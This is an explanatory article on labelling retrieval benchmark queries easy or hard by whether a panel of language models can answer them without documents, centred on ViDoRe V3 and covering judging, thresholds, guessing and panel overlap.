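# Labelling benchmark queries easy or hard by whether language models can answer them without documents

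## What is a closed-book test of a benchmark, and why run one?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks measure how well a system finds and uses documents. Their builders assemble a collection of reports, manuals or textbooks, write questions about it, and score the systems' answers. A closed-book test gives language models the same questions without the collection. When the models answer correctly, they are drawing on what they learned in training, and the builders can use the results to sort the questions into easy and hard.

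*ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026) is a document benchmark with 3,099 questions about some 26,000 pages. One of its ten collections consists of the 2024 annual reports of six large American financial institutions. A question on those reports begins "List the 3 components of regulatory capital under Basel III" and then asks what each component does. Basel III is the international standard for how much capital banks must hold, so someone who had read a recent banking textbook could answer without opening an annual report. Another question is "What was Citigroup's net interest margin in 2024?" Net interest margin is roughly the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays, as a percentage of its interest-earning assets. A textbook explains the term, but the figure for Citigroup in 2024 is in the bank's report or in something copied from it. *ViDoRe V3* gives both questions as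 illustrations without saying how either was labelled, but its labels are meant to separate questions that differ in this way.

Researchers call such questions queries, a word that also covers search phrases like "Bank of America preferred stock MM dividend rate". For each query in ViDoRe V3, human annotators looked through candidate pages, marked the ones that help to answer it (the gold pages), and wrote an answer from them. A model then merged the annotators' answers into one reference answer. Another language model, the judge, compares each response with the reference answer and counts it as correct if the two agree.

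### Two places an answer can come from

The systems under test use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which one component fetches documents that look relevant to the query and a language model then writes an answer with those documents in its input. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words and trained a retriever and a generator together. They called the Wikipedia index the system's non-parametric memory and the generator's trained weights its parametric memory. Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can produce from its weights without a source.

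One version of their model computes the probability of an answer $y$ to a query $x$ as

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

where $z$ runs over the few passages that the retriever ranks highest. The first factor is the weight the retriever gives to a passage. The second is the probability that the generator writes $y$ after reading the query and that passage. Nothing in the formula makes the second factor depend on $z$. Suppose the generator gives the right answer to the Basel query with probability 0.95 whatever passage it reads. The retriever's weights add up to one, so the sum is 0.95 too, and it stays there if the retriever returns six pages about wine.

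An early retrieval system built by Lewis and colleagues answered some questions correctly even when no retrieved passage contained the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real web queries, it scored 11.8% in those cases, where a system that can only copy answers out of passages would score zero.

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) had language models answer questions without any documents. They named the task closed-book question answering, after exams in which students must rely on what they studied beforehand. After fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs, their best model, with about 11 billion parameters, scored 42.8 on the WebQuestions dataset, against 42.4 for a strong retrieval system of the time. On Natural Questions, it scored 35.2 against the same system's 41.5. Bigger models did better on every dataset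 tested.

They also found that the scoring was too strict, accepting only answers that matched the reference text almost letter for letter. When they read 150 rejected responses, only 62% were plainly wrong. Some of the others used a longer form of the right person's name or gave a correct answer that the annotators had not listed. A judge that compares meanings avoids many of these false rejections, which matters in a closed-book test because the model has not seen the wording of the source.

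### Why a correct answer may say nothing about retrieval

If a RAG system answers the Basel query correctly, the retriever may have found the right page, or it may have returned irrelevant text that the model ignored and answered from memory. The benchmark gives the same point in both cases. A correct Citigroup figure is much better evidence that the system found the report. Someone who keeps the retriever but swaps in a model with broader training will see the score rise, and may conclude that the system has become better at finding things. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) says that a benchmark without a control for answers from memory "measures the backbone model rather than the retrieval product".

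ViDoRe V3 also scores the retriever alone, by checking how high the gold pages rank among the first ten pages returned. The answering model's memory cannot affect this score. But users want an answer rather than a list of pages, and only the final answer, which memory can affect, shows whether the model can read a table on the right page or combine two pages.

Benchmark builders can measure how well a model answers the questions without documents. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (2026) compares a model's accuracy with no documents to its accuracy with only the gold documents, which simulates perfect retrieval. The paper calls high accuracy with no documents knowledge leakage. If a hypothetical model scores 70% with no documents and 75% with the gold documents, even a perfect retriever can raise its score by only five points, so the benchmark is of little use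 for evaluating retrievers.

Subtracting a system's closed-book accuracy from its accuracy with retrieval gives only the net effect of retrieval, because retrieval can also cause errors. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) measures these errors with a "parametric suppression rate", the fraction of questions a model answers correctly from memory that it then gets wrong with retrieval. A system that goes from 50 correct answers to 60 may have gained ten, or it may have gained eighteen and lost eight. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing results query by query. This is a reason to label each query instead of publishing a single closed-book score for the benchmark.

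The share of questions that models can answer without documents varies widely between benchmarks. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reran a retrieval pipeline with the retrieved text removed and the model and prompt template unchanged. When told to give a best guess, the model scored 0.67 on questions from KILT, a Wikipedia-based benchmark, so most of what the pipeline got right there needed no retrieval. On two other benchmarks, LOONG and BrowseComp+, it had almost no usable knowledge of the answers. When it wasn't pressed to guess, it gave no confident correct answers on any of the three, so the wording of a closed-book prompt can decide the result. Databricks AI Research reports in *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) that leading models answer fewer than 5% of its 133 questions from memory; the questions concern figures in nearly a century of U.S. Treasury Bulletins. ViDoRe V3 is in between. Loison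 and colleagues put its public queries to six models without the documents, and for 48.6% of the queries at least one model answered correctly.

### Two older ways of splitting a test into easy and hard

The idea of removing part of a test's input to see whether the test still works is older than RAG. An influential example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, makes it false, or does neither. For the SNLI and MultiNLI datasets, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone.

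Without the premise, the classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always picking the most common label scores 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored between 52% and 54%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. It should have scored close to these baselines, since without a premise there is nothing to infer from, but the crowd workers had written hypotheses in predictable ways. To make a false hypothesis they often used a negation, so words like "nobody" and "nothing" predicted the label. To make a true one they used more general words, such as "animal" for "dog". Hypotheses that might be true or false tended to be longer and to mention a purpose that the premise had not given.

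Gururangan and colleagues then called every test example that the classifier got right Easy and every other example Hard, and rescored three leading published models on each group. The best model scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, with 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. A good part of the models' scores therefore came from examples that could be labelled from the crowd workers' habits alone. Those habits don't explain all of the models' success, since 72.7% is still far above the one-in-three rate expected from guessing. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) finds that classifiers of this kind also succeed on hypotheses written by language models, so the weakness is not limited to crowd work.

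The other split dates from the same month. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, collected 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from school tests, for pupils of about 8 to 13, and named the set ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge. They ran two simple solvers on every question. One joined the question to each answer option in turn, searched a large body of web text for a matching sentence, and chose the option with the best match. The other looked at which words keep company. For two words or short phrases $x$ and $y$ it computed

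$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

which is large when $x$ and $y$ turn up close together more often than they would by chance, and it chose the option whose words had the strongest average association with the words of the question.

If either solver answered a question correctly, it went into the Easy Set, which has 5,197 questions. The 2,590 questions that both solvers got wrong make up the Challenge Set. A question about which property of air a barometer measures is Easy because many web pages state that barometers measure air pressure. A question about which property of a mineral you can determine just by looking at it is a Challenge question. The answer is luster, but few web pages state this, and "mineral" occurs more often near "hardness", one of the wrong options, than near "luster".

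Clark and colleagues wanted to steer research away from simple methods, which had dominated the scores on earlier science tests, so people kept improving them. On the Challenge Set, none of the other systems they tried did significantly better than guessing, which gets 25%, while most of them scored between 50% and 63% on the Easy Set. Some of the difficulty came from the filter itself. The search solver scored about 1% on the Challenge Set, nearly by definition. With a different body of text to search, it scored about 20%, close to a guess. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) still uses the Challenge questions to compare models.

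Like the inference classifier, a closed-book panel withholds something the task supposedly needs. ViDoRe V3's rule, like the ARC filter, labels an item easy after a single success. But an easy label means something rather different here.

The inference classifier had trained on thousands of examples from the same dataset and picked up on a flaw in how people had written them. A panel model hasn't trained on the benchmark's queries unless they leaked into its training data. It can answer the Basel query because the answer is in many books, so a correct answer doesn't necessarily mean the query is flawed. A panel model also has to write out its answer, with no options or fixed labels to choose from, so it is less likely to guess correctly, except on yes/no queries.

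An "easy" label in ARC means nearly the opposite of one in ViDoRe V3. Both ARC solvers relied on a huge body of text, and one was a search engine, so neither was closed-book. An ARC question is easy if crude retrieval or word association succeeds, whereas a ViDoRe V3 query is easy if retrieval is unnecessary. The Citigroup query might be easy for a search engine with the right report in its index but hard for a panel with no documents.

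The tools also differ in strength. The 2018 filters were deliberately crude, much weaker than the systems researchers then tested on the remaining items. A panel consists of general-purpose language models like those RAG systems use to write answers. It therefore gives a fairer estimate of how well such a system could have done without its retriever, but the labels also depend on which models are in the panel.

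### What a builder can do with the easy queries

A builder can delete the easy queries. *RECON* (2026), a test of how AI agents remember and combine long case files, deletes questions that at least two of three models answer closed-book. However, Bowman and Dahl (2021) warn in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that selecting for model failure does not by itself make a benchmark useful. A builder can also cap the easy queries at a fixed share of the benchmark. A third option is to keep them all and report scores on the easy and hard queries separately, as Loison and colleagues do in ViDoRe V3 and Khudov does in *OenoBench* (2026), a multiple-choice test of wine knowledge.

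## How does a panel of models label each query easy or hard?

ViDoRe V3 labels the 2,419 queries in its eight public collections easy or hard. To make the labels, Loison and colleagues put each query to six models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B from Alibaba. The models receive nothing from the benchmark except the text of the query. In the prompt, Loison and colleagues ask for a "very precise and concise answer" and tell the models to output "I don't know" if they can't give one.

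A seventh model, GPT-5.2, then judges the answers. It reads the query, the reference answer and the panel model's answer, but not the pages that the reference answer is based on. A query is easy if GPT-5.2 accepts at least one of the six answers, and hard otherwise. GPT-5.2 judged about 14,500 answers in total, and about 1,175 queries were labelled easy.

A query is easy even if only one of the six panel models answers it correctly. For example, the question about Citigroup's net interest margin is easy if five models answer "I don't know" and the sixth gives the right figure.

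### What counts as a correct answer

GPT-5.2 grades each answer Correct, Partially Correct or Incorrect. An answer is Correct if it has all the core information in the reference, even if it leaves out small details. It is Partially Correct if it has some of that information but also has significant omissions or a lot of unrequested material. Otherwise it is Incorrect. Loison and colleagues write that the judge returns a binary label, but they don't explain how the three grades become two. Presumably only Correct counts. If Partially Correct counts too, some of the 48.6% are queries that no panel model could answer in full.

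This matters most for queries with several parts. On the Basel III query, a model may well name the three components but leave out their roles, particularly when told to be very concise. About a quarter of the benchmark's queries are open-ended, like "What drives the rise in women's workforce involvement in EU nations?" A sensible one-line answer can easily leave out half of what the annotators found in the reports. The query is then hard on the strict reading, even though the panel can answer much of it.

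Other builders state their policy on incomplete answers more clearly. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GACC-Bench*, test how well models shorten long texts while keeping what a user will need later. They also run a closed-book check, in which they tell the models to answer every part of the question, and their judge marks any incomplete answer as incorrect. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a closed-book test of obscure facts that can have more than one verified answer, keeps partial answers as a category of their own. A response is complete if it contains all the reference answers and no wrong one. It is partial if it contains at least one reference answer, but not all of them, and no wrong one. Any wrong answer makes it a failure. If $C$ and $P$ are the shares of complete and partial responses, then

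$$K = \frac{C}{C+P}$$

is the share of complete responses among those that got something right and nothing wrong. A panel graded this way could separate queries that models half know from queries they know nothing about.

Labels also depend on how strictly an answer's wording must match the reference. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) labels each question known or unknown for one model at a time, rather than for a panel, by whether the model's closed-book answer matches the reference text exactly, apart from capitals, articles and punctuation. By this standard, the largest model tested, with 7 billion parameters, answered 18.5% of the questions correctly. A more relaxed standard raised that model's scores by about six points, which is large relative to 18.5%.

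### How far to trust the judge

To check the judge's consistency, Loison and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade the same set of answers from Gemini 3 Pro five times. The average score was 72.09%, with a standard deviation between runs of only 0.22 points. They also report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement defined as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is how often two verdicts on the same answer disagree and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree by chance. Alpha was 0.91. With 72% of answers correct, $D_e$ is about $2 \times 0.72 \times 0.28 \approx 0.40$, so two gradings disagree on about $0.09 \times 0.40$, or 3.6%, of the answers. The average hardly moves because the changes in the two directions nearly cancel. For a label on a single query they don't cancel.

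In a second check, they also generated new answers for each run, using the two collections they considered most challenging. Alpha fell to 0.80 and the average score was 65.74%, which by the same arithmetic means that about 9% of verdicts differ between two runs. So asking the same model again changes more verdicts than regrading the same answer. Neither check used the panel's closed-book answers. The figures for those could be better or worse, because "I don't know" is easy to grade but a half-remembered answer to an open-ended query is not.

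A judge can also be consistently wrong, which only a comparison with human graders would reveal. Liu and colleagues' judge agreed with human graders on 112 of 114 answers. For *RECON*, annotators labelled 100 free-form answers. One judge model agreed with them on 91% and another on 90%, while two annotators agreed with each other on 86%. The two judges come from different companies because models tend to favour answers from their own family. In ViDoRe V3, the only judge and three of the six panel members are OpenAI models.

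When one accepted answer is enough to label a query easy, wrong acceptances affect the labels more than wrong rejections. Suppose the judge accepts 2% of wrong answers. If all six models answer a query wrongly, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one answer is $1 - 0.98^6$, or about 11%. A wrong rejection changes the label only when the judge accepts no other model's answer.

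In *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) grade answers with a program instead of a judge model. The program checks for the right article number and for the right value within a tolerance. Their benchmark, FiscalQA Pro, asks about past versions of the French tax code, such as the standard corporate tax rate for 2018, which was 33⅓%. The rate is now 25%, and they worry that a judge model would accept the current rate because it matches the model's own memory. Their method works well for tax rates, but it couldn't grade an open-ended answer, such as an explanation of why more women are in work.

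### How many models have to be right

Let $c_i$ be 1 if the judge accepts the answer of panel model $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. With $n$ models and a threshold $t$,

$$\text{a query is easy if } \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i \ge t$$

and hard otherwise. ViDoRe V3 uses $t = 1$, the any-correct rule. A majority rule sets $t$ to the smallest whole number above $n/2$, and a unanimity rule sets $t = n$. Raising $t$ on a fixed set of answers can only turn easy queries into hard ones, and the effect can be large. The weakest model on the ViDoRe V3 panel answered 21.5% of the queries, so under unanimity the easy share could not have been above 21.5%. Under the any-correct rule, the same answers give 48.6%.

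Because the threshold is low, a single success, which may be due to chance, is enough to label a query "easy", whereas "hard" requires six failures.

*RECON* uses a majority rule. Three models (GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) attempt all 1,604 questions without the case files, and a question counts as guessable if at least two of them answer correctly. Abstaining counts as failure, as does a wrong answer. The rule removed 190 questions (11.8%) and left 1,414. Requiring two correct answers instead of one suits this benchmark because a program invented its criminal, medical and financial cases, so no model can have learned about them from real-world sources. A correct closed-book answer must come from luck, clues in the question, or a general sense of how such cases go, and one correct answer out of three is weak evidence of anything but luck.

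*OfficeQA Pro* also uses a unanimity rule, but for a different purpose. After its builders removed questions that models could answer from memory, 246 remained. They gave these to two AI agents with access to the documents and labelled a question Easy if both agents got it right. They then removed the 113 Easy questions, which left the 133 in *OfficeQA Pro*. "Easy" here means strong systems can already do the task with the documents, so the label can't be compared with the one in ViDoRe V3.

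### What guessing does to each rule

Multiple-choice questions show how much the threshold matters. Suppose a question has four options and six models pick one at random, independently of each other. Each misses with probability 0.75, so all six miss with probability $0.75^6 \approx 0.18$. The any-correct rule would therefore label 82% of such questions easy, though no model knows anything. With three guessers and a threshold of two, the figure is

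$$3 \times 0.25^2 \times 0.75 + 0.25^3 \approx 0.16$$

or 16%. The table gives the chance that pure guessing makes a question easy under several rules.

| Answer format | At least 1 of 6 | At least 4 of 6 | All 6 | At least 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 98.4% | 34.4% | 1.6% | 50.0% |
| Four options | 82.2% | 3.8% | 0.02% | 15.6% |
| Six options | 66.5% | 0.9% | 0.002% | 7.4% |

Adding models to the panel without raising the threshold $t$ makes the rule more lenient. If two correct answers were enough on a panel of six, guessing would make 47% of four-option questions easy, about three times the figure for a panel of three with the same threshold.

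Models learn from much of the same text and tend to pick the same options, so their guesses aren't independent. If they all always picked the same option, the panel would guess like a single model, and every rule would label 25% of four-option questions easy by chance. Correlated guesses therefore make the any-correct rule mislabel fewer questions than the table implies, and make a majority rule mislabel somewhat more.

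In *RECON*, 392 of the questions ask for one of six options. If all three models had guessed independently on these, the two-of-three rule would have removed about 29 of them. A rule that removed every question at least one model answered correctly would have removed about 165.

ViDoRe V3 has no answer options, so a model has to write out its answer and has almost no chance of producing a bank's margin or a list of occupation codes by pure luck. But a model that can narrow a figure down to twenty equally likely values will guess right one time in twenty. If six such models guess independently, the query will be labelled easy 26% of the time because at least one model will be right.

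Letting models abstain should reduce guessing, if they use the option. ViDoRe V3 lets a model say "I don't know" but doesn't penalize wrong answers. *RECON* gives models more reason to abstain. It instructs them to do so when they can't determine the answer with confidence, and a wrong choice on a six-option question loses 0.2 points, so a random guess scores zero on average. Even so, the three models abstained on only about 15% to 20% of the retained questions, and nearly all of their other answers to these questions were wrong.

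Yes/no queries remain exposed. One in ViDoRe V3 is "Did JPMorganChase execute more than half of its planned repurchase program?" A model that knows nothing about the program has an even chance of being right if it answers. Suppose each panel model guesses on a fraction $g$ of such queries and abstains on the rest. The chance that a query comes out easy is then

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{g}{2}\right)^6$$

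which is 47% when $g$ is only 0.2. Yes/no queries made up about 16% of the benchmark after an automatic filtering step. Even if every one of them came out easy by luck, they would account for no more than about a third of the easy label. The true contribution is probably well below that, but Loison and colleagues break down the closed-book results by collection and by model, not by type of query, so nobody can read it off their figures.

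### Attempts, reasoning and the wording of the prompt

A language model normally picks its words with some randomness, so it may answer a query correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. If it succeeds with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$. The share of questions answered correctly at least once in $k$ attempts is called pass@k. If six models each have a 10% chance of answering a query correctly, the any-correct rule labels it easy 47% of the time with one attempt per model and 92% of the time with four.

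FiscalQA Pro shows how hard it is to establish by repeated testing that a question is hard. Cymbler and colleagues gave each candidate question to eleven models, four times each, and dropped it if any of the 44 attempts contained the right value. When they later ran the same models once each on the 209 remaining questions, at least one model gave the right value on 37 of them (17.7%). GPT-5.5 did so on 25 questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on 16.

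Cymbler and colleagues attribute this to random variation and to models working out a value they had not memorised. That is plausible, because a model that answers a question correctly a fifth of the time still has a 41% chance of failing all four attempts. Also, six of the eleven models ran with the randomness turned off, so their four attempts amounted to little more than one. One open model had also gone out of service in the meantime, and a larger one replaced it.

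In *GACC-Bench*, Liu and colleagues remove a question if any of four models answers it correctly closed-book. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which answers the questions in their main experiments, still got 6.46% of the remaining 2,571 questions right without the source text. A hard label from one round of answers is therefore best read as meaning that models rarely answer the question correctly, not that they don't know the answer.

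How long a model may reason before it answers also matters, even for plain questions of fact, where there is nothing to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both on the ViDoRe V3 panel. It used two sets of 1,000 factual questions and drew up to 100 answers to each question. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of questions correctly at the first attempt without reasoning and about 28% with it.

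Part of the gain came from more computation. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, Flash still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The rest seems to come from facts the model recalls as it reasons. For example, Flash named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got the answer right when it reasoned and listed the kings in order. So a builder who turns reasoning off to save money will get more hard labels from the same models, including some for queries that a RAG system can answer from memory when it is allowed to reason.

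The wording of the prompt has a similar effect, as the best-guess instruction in *From Crawled to Published* showed. The ViDoRe V3 prompt falls between pressing for a guess and asking only for confident answers, because it invites models to abstain but does not require confidence. The closed-book prompt in *GACC-Bench* does not mention abstaining, which should lead models to guess more and remove more questions.

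### Graded labels

Instead of choosing a threshold, a builder can record the share of panel models that succeed,

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

which in ViDoRe V3 would run from 0 to 1 in steps of one sixth. A query that only one model answered would then have a different label from one that all six answered.

The published accuracies show that this would add something. Adding up the six models' accuracies and dividing by the easy share gives the average number of models that answered an easy query correctly, which is 3.9 out of six. So most easy queries probably don't owe their label to one lucky answer. But the average is 4.9 for the computer science textbooks and only 2.4 for the American bank reports. Most easy computer science queries are ones that nearly every panel model can answer, while many easy bank queries are ones that most of the models get wrong.

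One attempt from each of six models gives a coarse scale, and a score of one sixth could still be luck. Several attempts per model would make the scale finer but take proportionately more computation. A graded label also lets readers choose the threshold. If a builder publishes the six verdicts for each query, anyone who distrusts the any-correct rule can set $t$ to 2 or 4 and recompute the split without running any models.

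## Which models should be on the panel?

The six verdicts on a query depend on which models the builder asks. Loison and colleagues chose theirs "to span different model families and capability levels". The table shows how often each model answered correctly without the documents.

| Panel model | Company | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 42.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | 34.3% |
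| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 32.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | OpenAI | 29.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Alibaba | 21.5% |

The panel's range is narrower than it might seem, because three of the six models come from OpenAI and four have accuracies within six points of each other.

### What five more models add to GPT-5

GPT-5 alone would have produced about 86% of the easy labels. The six models together label 48.6% of queries easy, with every query counted equally. Recalculated the same way from the published table, GPT-5's share is 41.6%, so the other five models add 7.0 points, or about 170 queries. The 42.9% average for GPT-5 gives each of the eight collections the same weight, so subtracting it from 48.6% understates the other models' contribution, at 5.7 points.

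By the same calculation, GPT-5 failed on about 1,410 queries, and the other five models together answered 12% of those. Some of these successes may be lucky guesses or judging errors rather than knowledge GPT-5 lacks, since more answers create more chances for both. If the judge accepted 1% of wrong answers and the five models never abstained, its mistakes alone would make about 70 of the 1,410 queries count as easy.

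The English finance collection shows how much the models overlap. Their accuracies there run from 3.9% to 25.2%. If each model's success on a query were independent of the others', the share of queries with at least one success would be

$$1-(1-0.252)(1-0.168)(1-0.133)(1-0.087)(1-0.074)(1-0.039)\approx 0.56$$

or 56%. If the other five models knew only things that GPT-5 also knew, the share would be 25.2%, GPT-5's own accuracy. The actual figure is 31.7%, much closer to complete overlap than to independence. So the models mostly know the same things. This makes sense if a ratio that every banking textbook defines is familiar to all six, and a figure from one bank's annual report is familiar to hardly any.

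Models in larger pools also answer many of the same questions correctly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) examines how much a company could gain by sending each question to the model best at it. The highest accuracy this could reach is the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly, which is also the easy share under the any-correct rule. For 15 models, that share was 96.7% on a mix of standard tests, where the best single model scored 92.3%. On the harder MMLU-Pro, it was 97.0%, against 85.0% for the best model. This 12-point gain is larger than the seven-point gain in ViDoRe V3, but MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice, and with 15 models, at least one will guess the right answer to many questions.

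Chen also measured how strongly the models' errors correlate. On the mix of tests, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Replacing GPT-5-mini with a similarly strong model from a fourth company should therefore add some variety, but not much.

Correlations between pairs of models also understate how often all the models on a panel fail together. All 67 models in one pool failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). That is about two and a half times the rate Chen predicted from the pairwise correlations, although the ratio is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems. If closed-book panels behave the same way, adding models will shrink the set of hard queries more slowly than we would expect from the pairwise correlations.

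One way to express the overlap is as a number of independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) does this for nine models that act as judges. If $n$ models have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. At the same correlation a panel of six would be worth about two independent models. Judging is a different task from answering from memory, so this is only a rough guide to ViDoRe V3.

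Picking the best model from each company may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the wrong answers 71 models gave to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. These figures measure how often models give the same wrong answer, not how often they fail on the same questions. If the pattern carries over, the strongest models duplicate each other most.

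### Why the strongest model matters most

Since the models overlap so much, the strongest one largely determines the labels under the any-correct rule. A panel without a strong model can produce labels that don't hold for strong models. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, shows this with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an examination for Ukrainian judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, only the four answer options, eight times per question with the options shuffled. He dropped the question if Haiku picked the right option at least five times.

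On the 8,128 questions that remained, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%. After a correction for models that favour one position, such as always choosing A, only four of the eighteen other models did much better than chance: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. So the filter worked against most models but failed against some of the strongest. This is only an analogy, because a closed-book panel hides the documents rather than the question, but it gives a reason to expect that a strong model can answer many of the queries that a weak panel labels hard.

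Weak models do little harm under the any-correct rule, apart from adding chances for lucky guesses and judging errors. Other rules give them more influence. *HeurekaBench* (2026), which tests AI systems as scientific assistants, discards a multiple-choice question only if GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answer it correctly, so the question stays if the weaker model fails. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) removes a question about an image if models that can't see the image average at least two thirds on it. Adding weak models to a panel like this lowers the average, so the benchmark keeps more questions that a strong model can answer without the image.

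A weak model can add grades of difficulty if the builder records how many models answer each query. If the ViDoRe V3 models were perfectly nested, so that each one knew everything the weaker ones knew, all six would answer 21.5% of the queries, and GPT-5 alone would answer another 8.6%. The four models in between would divide the remaining 12.8 points unevenly, and their accuracies are so close that two of the grades would hold only about 1.5% of the queries each. A model much weaker than Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B would add more to the scale than a second model at GPT-5-nano's level. Real models are not perfectly nested, though, and GPT-5-mini, for example, beat GPT-5 on the computer science textbooks.

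These grades are useful because many RAG systems run on small models to save money. If even GPT-5-nano can answer a query from memory, hardly any system needs to retrieve a document for it. But a query is also labelled easy when only GPT-5 can answer it, and a system built on a small model probably still needs a document for that query.

### Filtering with a relative of the model under test

Suppose two unrelated models can each answer half of a benchmark's queries without documents, and a builder keeps only the queries that the first model missed. The first model can answer none of the remaining queries, while the second can still answer about half, so the selection alone has put the first model behind. A newer version of the first model may also be at a disadvantage if it can answer mostly the same queries.

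Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models of the time, which had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters. They used four datasets. Two were SNLI and MultiNLI, the inference datasets on which Gururangan and colleagues had made their easy/hard split. The others, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Each of the 18 models took a turn as the adversary, the model used to find and remove easy examples. The filtering algorithm, AFLite, works like this:

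1. Train the adversary briefly on a small part of the training data, then use it to turn every example into a list of numbers.
2. Train a simple classifier on the numbers for a random part of the training examples, and have it predict the answers to the test examples. Repeat this with many random parts.
3. For each test example, compute the share of these classifiers that got it right, and remove the example if the share reaches a set threshold.
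4. Remove the most predictable training examples in a similar way, and go back to step 2 with what is left. Stop when a round finds few examples to remove.

Phang and colleagues then trained all 18 models in full, separately from the filtering, and scored them on each filtered test. Filtering with a stronger adversary generally made the test harder for every model. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

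The rankings also became unstable and depended on which adversary had filtered the examples. This is partly because a handful of examples can move a model several places once all 18 models score between 35% and 45%. Human annotators had also tended to disagree on the examples that remained after filtering.

The filtering most hurt the rankings of models closely related to the adversary. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on the version filtered by that same pretrained model. Nearly all the models fell by several places, and none rose. They found signs of the same effect in ANLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool a particular model. In two of its three rounds that model was RoBERTa-Large, which scored well below chance on those examples, while most other models scored at about chance.

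Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of adversaries as a partial remedy. The ViDoRe V3 panel is such a group, but the any-correct rule limits how much that helps, because all six panel models score zero closed-book on the hard queries by construction. The handicap therefore affects models from three companies instead of one, and a model from a fourth company might gain from it.

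One result in ViDoRe V3 suggests that the labels don't strongly favour models unrelated to those on the panel. Kimi K2, a Moonshot AI model, has no relative on the panel. When it and Gemini 3 Pro answered from the same retrieved text, Kimi K2 was 1.3 points ahead on easy queries and 7.1 points behind on hard ones. If the labels strongly favoured unrelated models, Kimi K2 should have done better against Gemini 3 Pro on the hard queries than on the easy ones. But this is only one pair of models, and Kimi K2 may simply be worse at reading documents.

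Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for a bias of this kind in their own benchmark, *JMedEthicBench*, which tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. They gave each candidate request to five models from different families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen) and kept it if at least two refused. The hard label in ViDoRe V3 marks queries that the panel failed, but this filter keeps requests that its models handled well, so the concern was that it would inflate the five families' scores.

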